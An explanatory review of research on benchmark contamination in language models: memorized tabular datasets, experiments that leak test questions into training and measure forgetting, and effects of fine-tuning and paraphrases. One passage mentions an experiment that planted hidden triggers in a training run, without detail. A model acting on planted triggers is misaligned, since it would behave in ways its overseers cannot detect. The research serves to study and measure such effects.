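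### Do the findings hold for newer models?

For Adult, the pattern has barely changed. In *CoRTeC*, Nnona (2026) ran tabmemcheck on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Given the column names and the start of the first row, the model reproduced rows 2 to 25 exactly, but it completed none of 25 rows from random places in the file. Such memorization can matter even to people who never use Adult as a test. When Nnona had a language model generate 300 new rows from the column names alone, about 70% of them were copied from the public file.

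Smaller open models recite less. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues ran the four tests on six models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. None could recite any of Adult, and the best completed 12 of 250 rows of Titanic. On Iris, the models completed between 1 and 182 of 250 rows. Silvestri and colleagues conclude that verbatim tests are too coarse, and object that the tests include no rule for when a result counts as contamination.

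They propose multiple-choice questions instead. In one kind, the model is given a row with some values missing and chooses among five ways to fill them in. If it beats random guessing by a statistically significant margin, they call the dataset contaminated for that model. By this standard, Adult and Titanic were contaminated for all six models in their final comparison, and Iris and a table of credit card defaults were contaminated for most. The test found no sign of contamination for Diabetes in any of the six, although GPT-4 could recite that dataset.

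The objection about the missing rule is fair, but a model can beat random guessing without having seen the dataset. If a row of Adult describes someone as a husband, for example, the model can infer that he is married. Silvestri and colleagues treat beating random guessing as the weakest grade of evidence. They also compare the models with guesses based on how common each value is, but this doesn't rule out such inferences. Their method will detect exposure that recitation misses, though it will sometimes mistake general knowledge for exposure.

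In another test, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one class from Claude Opus 4.6's prompt, then asked it to label rows of that class. An ordinary algorithm scores zero because it never predicts a label it hasn't seen. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and mostly recovered them for Wine and a bank dataset. This is good evidence that Claude already knew something about these datasets, but it doesn't show that it had memorized the rows. Claude could have known how iris species differ, or guessed that unusual rows belonged to a missing class.

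Language models do not always memorize old public datasets. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tests nine models for memorization of three long-established chemistry datasets. The models reproduced exact values from these datasets about as rarely as from a dataset published after their training, although they reproduced standard atomic weights almost without error.

Researchers can sometimes directly search the training data of models built for tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) does this for Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 trained on about four million tables. It reports contamination in eight of the ten datasets on which the model did best. In one, on women's employment, all 753 test rows were in the training data with their answers, and the model scored 99.6%.

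Another of the ten would have passed an ordinary check for duplicates. The task was to name the weekday of an exercise session from its date. None of the session records they searched for was in the training data, but a search for one of the dates together with "Tuesday" found 844 matches in unrelated tables.

Gorla and Puduppully also trained the same base model on general instructions and on examples of one answer format. In this format, the values are split into four equally large groups, from lowest to highest, and the model predicts which group a number belongs to. Tabula-8B beat this model by 18 points on 12 financial datasets, but the two were level on 14 others. This is consistent with memorization, but some of the financial tasks also had another column that revealed the answer. Because they looked for contamination only in the datasets with the best scores, Gorla and Puduppully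 cannot say whether it was rarer among the rest.

*FlexTab* (2026) reports that its model, a smaller one that learns from the examples it is given, did relatively worse on a benchmark with many leaked datasets than on one with only two. The paper suggests that models of this kind are too small to gain much from memorized data.

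## Does contamination always spoil a test score?

Outsiders did not know what text GPT-4 had trained on, so Bordt's tests on tables could only estimate how much memorization had raised its scores. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured the effect of leaked test questions directly in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025). They trained language models from scratch and deliberately included test questions in the training data. A few copies of a question could raise a model's score considerably, but the gain could disappear if the model then trained on enough new text.

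### Leaking questions on purpose

Bordt and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects from school science to everyday physical reasoning. They kept 10,000 holdout questions out of the training data. They inserted the rest, with their correct answers, at random places in the ordinary web text used for training, repeating each question 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. Every group had the same mix of benchmarks, so without contamination a model should score about the same on all of them. Any lead over the holdout score is therefore the effect of the inserted copies. The models had between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

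This comparison fails if a leaked question reveals the answer to a holdout question, and all the benchmarks contained near-duplicates. PiQA, for example, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". Bordt and colleagues removed such pairs with a program that finds similar strings. To check that this had worked, they trained one model on many leaked questions and another on none. The first scored over 97% on the questions it had seen, but 42.2% on the holdout questions, where the second scored 41.9%.

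### Model size, training data and repetition

The results depend on how much text a model sees for its size. According to the Chinchilla rule, which takes its name from a 2022 model, the best use of a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the Chinchilla multiple is

$$m=\frac{D}{20N}$$

A model with 124 million parameters reaches *m* = 1 after about 2.5 billion tokens. Developers now often train well past this point. OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, or 17.5 times its Chinchilla amount.

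The effect of contamination grew with the number of times the leaked questions appeared in the training data. A 350-million-parameter model trained on 7 billion tokens scored 11 points higher on leaked questions than on unseen ones when each leaked question appeared 4 times, and 51 points higher when each appeared 144 times.

The effect of contamination shrank with more training data. For the 124-million-parameter model, including 12 copies of test questions raised the score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of training data, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

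Larger models gained more from the same leak. On 7 billion tokens, 4 copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. But 7 billion tokens is 2.8 times the Chinchilla amount for the smallest model and only about a fifth of it for the largest. The fairer comparison is between models that each trained on exactly their Chinchilla amount:

| Parameters | Holdout score | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
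|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

With 4 copies, the gain rises from 6 points to about 16 and then levels off. Contamination can clearly spoil a score at this multiple. Bordt and colleagues infer that even one copy of 10,000 questions, which would make up about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data, could add as much as 3 points.

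### How a model forgets

Extra training data might help only because it makes leaked questions a smaller share of the total. To test whether models also forget the questions, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies between the first and second Chinchilla amounts of training data, then continued with clean text. At *m* = 3, the 124-million-parameter model still did better on every leaked group than on the holdout questions. By *m* = 7, they found no remaining difference in accuracy, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

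The clean text has to be new for the model to forget the leaked questions completely. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead, its advantage on those questions levelled off above zero. This may explain why earlier researchers, who often made many passes over one dataset, found that models never forget some examples.

Timing also matters. Among questions scattered at random through training, those that appeared mostly early had the weakest effect. The effect was strongest for questions spread evenly over the whole run, even compared with those concentrated near the end.

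Bordt and colleagues then tested forgetting at a larger scale by continuing the training of a partly trained OLMo-7B. Adding four copies of each question from four benchmarks raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 25,000 more steps, or 13% of the remaining training, the model had lost 87% of this gain. Its scores on two of the benchmarks were back to normal, and the other two were still about 2 points too high. A version with about 1 billion parameters followed almost the same forgetting curve with 5.9 times fewer tokens, matching the ratio of the two models' sizes. This supports measuring training data in Chinchilla multiples, though the comparison covers only one pair of models. The copies also came in a single block, which should be easier to forget than copies spread through training.

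### What weight decay can explain

Nobody can afford to repeat these experiments on the largest models, so Bordt and colleagues looked for a way to estimate forgetting from a model's training settings. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, does two things at each step. It shrinks all the parameters slightly, which is the weight decay described earlier, and it adds an update computed from the current batch of text. If *θ* stands for the parameters, *γ* for the learning rate (the size of the steps), *λ* for the weight decay setting and *ĝ* for the update direction, then

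$$\theta_t=(1-\gamma_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1}-\gamma_t\,\hat g_t$$

Every later step multiplies an earlier update by another factor slightly below 1. By step *t*₂, the update from step *t*₁ therefore keeps only the share

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

Since log(1 - *x*) is never more than -*x*, the logarithm of *w* is at most -*λ* times the sum of the learning rates. Over *T* steps with average learning rate *γ̄*, this gives

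$$\log w\le-\lambda\bar\gamma T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\le\varepsilon\quad\text{once}\quad T\ge\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda\bar\gamma}$$

With a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, an update shrinks to 5% of its original size after log(20)/(0.1 × 0.0003) steps, or about 100,000. Large training runs can last more than a million steps. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so the last updates hardly decay.

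The formula proves that an update fades, but not that the model forgets the text behind it. An early update also affects every later one, because training computes each update from the current parameters. A model that learns basic grammar in the first tenth of training retains it to the end, however far those first updates have decayed, because later text keeps reinforcing it. The model could retain a leaked question in the same way if related text keeps appearing.

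The case for using the formula is therefore mainly experimental. Bordt and colleagues continued training the contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four different weight decay settings. The model forgot faster at higher settings, and in all four cases it forgot faster than the formula predicted. It also forgot a good deal without weight decay, so new updates must also overwrite old ones. They conclude that the formula probably gives a lower limit on the speed of forgetting, but they tested this on only one small model.

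The formula suggests that OLMo-7B has forgotten the text from the first 40% of its training and, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, that Meta's Llama 3 405B has forgotten the first 10%. This offers limited reassurance, because a question that leaked onto many web pages would also appear in the rest of the training data. Llama 3 405B also trained on about 15 trillion tokens for its 405 billion parameters, which is less than twice its Chinchilla amount. At that multiple, 12 copies still raised the score of Bordt's smallest model by 18 points. Meta estimated in its Llama 3 report that contamination might have added up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on another benchmark, HellaSwag.

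### Ten experiments in one training run

Training a model from scratch for each question takes a lot of computation, so Bordt and Pawelczyk combined ten experiments in one run, including one on contamination and one that planted hidden triggers. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 7 times its Chinchilla amount, which took 15 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It started with the same parameters as an existing open model, OLMo-2-1B, and trained on the same text in the same order, apart from the experiments. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the experiments.

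One experiment could change the result of another. For example, training on artificial maths problems might make a model better at benchmark questions, which would distort the contamination results. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each would have the same distribution of results regardless of which others were in the run. To test for this beforehand, they took a partly trained model and briefly continued its training, with one experiment's data replacing about 1% of the usual text. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments, and repeated the process for each of the other experiments.

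They first tried the test on benchmarks and found the connections they expected. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The test found no significant effect of one experiment on another. It is short, so it could miss interactions that build up slowly, and it does not suit the experiment on verbatim text described below. But the finished model also scored almost the same as OLMo-2-1B on holdout questions, 55.2% against 55.5%.

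The contamination results fit the earlier ones. Four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies about 19, less than in the smaller models at a similar multiple. The model again forgot most of what it had seen in one early stretch, but this time the questions it had seen 144 times still had a detectable effect after five more Chinchilla amounts of clean text. Bordt and Pawelczyk accept that a model may never entirely forget such heavy contamination. The effect was also significant for questions seen 4 times, but not for those seen between 4 and 144 times. They suspect this reflects differences between the groups of questions, so gaps of about a point are hard to interpret in this design.

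### Reciting text the model never saw

Another of the ten experiments complicates the idea of memorization. Bordt and Pawelczyk collected 1,000 passages for which a version of OLMo-2-1B, given 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. They then trained their own model on data with every exact copy of these passages removed, and it still completed 74.4% of them word for word.

Many of the passages were software licences and other standard text. The web contains many versions of the same licence that differ only in a name or a year, and a model can learn the wording from those. The 74.4% is not a rate for ordinary text, because Bordt and Pawelczyk chose passages that a very similar model had already memorized.

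The exact passages were never in the training data, so these completions are not memorization in the sense of reproducing training text. Reciting a passage therefore does not prove that a model trained on it. The evidence from tables is stronger, because similar texts would not contain a table's random values. Developers who delete exact copies of a test question may not remove its influence.

### Does forgetting hold up elsewhere?

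Bordt and colleagues warn that they studied only benchmark questions, and that models might forget random strings or personal information differently. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies, book passages and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. For nearly all kinds of text, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. A smaller model no longer had text memorized at the end of training if that text had appeared only in the first quarter. So models forget personal details too, but this offers limited protection. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, someone who already knew most of it could almost always get a missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

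Machine translation follows a similar pattern. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) leaked test sentences and their translations into the training data. They measured the effect in BLEU points, which count overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In one case, 100 copies added early in training raised the score by about 70 points, and the gain shrank to about 40 over roughly 100,000 steps. The average effect was 2.5 times as large in an 8-billion-parameter model as in one with 1 billion. Both models trained on 325 billion tokens, which is about 2 times the Chinchilla amount for the larger model and 16 times for the smaller, so one would expect from Bordt's results that the larger model would show the larger effect.

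The studies disagree about when contamination does the most harm. Kocyigit and colleagues, like Bordt, found that copies spread through training had the most lasting effect, but Wei and colleagues found that their model memorized more when all the copies came in the last quarter of training. In either case, a leak that continues until late in training is much more serious than one that stops early.

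Long training does not guarantee forgetting in practice. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in the popular maths test MATH-500. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and it often gave the right answer without seeing the whole question. It completed none of the problems in a test that came out after the model. The Qwen models trained on trillions of tokens, far more than the Chinchilla amount for a model of this size. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how many copies of the MATH-500 problems the training data contained or when in training they appeared, but evidently the model had not forgotten them.

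This contamination also misled researchers. Several groups had reported that Qwen models became better at maths even when training rewarded their answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500, but random rewards brought no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. The comparison is imperfect because arithmetic is a different skill from competition maths, but together with the recited problems, it makes memory the most likely explanation.

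### What happens after pretraining?

Bordt's experiments stop at the end of pretraining, but developers then fine-tune models on worked examples and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether these later stages can bring back what a model seems to have forgotten. They trained four small models on five copies of a maths test, GSM8K, and a programming test, followed by 23 billion tokens of other text. The contaminated models' advantage over clean ones nearly vanished, as Bordt would expect. They then trained both kinds of model on practice problems that did not include the test questions. In almost every case the contaminated model scored higher again, by 2 to 4 points.

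If this is right, Bordt's "completely forgotten" means only that the leak no longer shows up in the score at that moment. The evidence is suggestive because nearly all the gaps are in the same direction, but it isn't strong. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the margin of error for a difference between two models is nearly 4 points, even before counting random variation between training runs.

Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on copies of a maths test that requires written solutions. They confirmed that fresh text dilutes contamination. Fine-tuning on separate practice problems then made models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test better at predicting its solutions, but made heavily contaminated models worse, apparently because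 they lost some of what they had memorized. These models were much smaller than Kocyigit and Yildirim's, and many were trained on far more copies, so both findings may be right.

Test questions can also leak into the later stages of training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a newer open model, and found at least 49.5% of the questions from the logic benchmark ZebraLogic in its reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers had reported a score on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error. Outsiders would struggle to notice such a leak in a closed model. According to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), existing methods do little better than guessing at detecting leaks into reinforcement learning data,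 although the paper proposes one that does better.

### Do paraphrases count?

Bordt and colleagues inserted only exact copies of test questions. They left out paraphrases because their models were probably too small to make much use of them, and the results would have understated the danger for larger models. Earlier researchers had trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions and raised its accuracy by more than 20 points.

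Paraphrased test questions seem to do less harm when they appear in pretraining data. Wei and colleagues added paraphrased questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to the pretraining data, and their models still failed to answer the originals. Schaeffer and colleagues leaked exact copies of test questions into the training data and then reworded the test, and the gains from the leak disappeared.

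The results for fine-tuning are different. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for "semantic duplicates", their term for training examples that teach a model to solve a particular test question without sharing its wording. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP question.

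They then fine-tuned three models at this rate on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than cleanly trained ones on the other half, which they had never seen in any form. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse. The reworded problems also made up a fairly large share of the fine-tuning data, 5%, because they covered half the benchmark at once. This is closer to practising for an exam than to memorizing the answers, but the score is still a poor guide to general reasoning if the skill doesn't carry over to other tests.

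It also shows a weakness in measuring contamination with holdout questions. Bordt and colleagues checked that their leaked questions did not raise the holdout score, but leaked questions might raise it during fine-tuning. A developer who compares scores on leaked and unleaked questions from the same benchmark could then find no difference, even though contamination had raised both.
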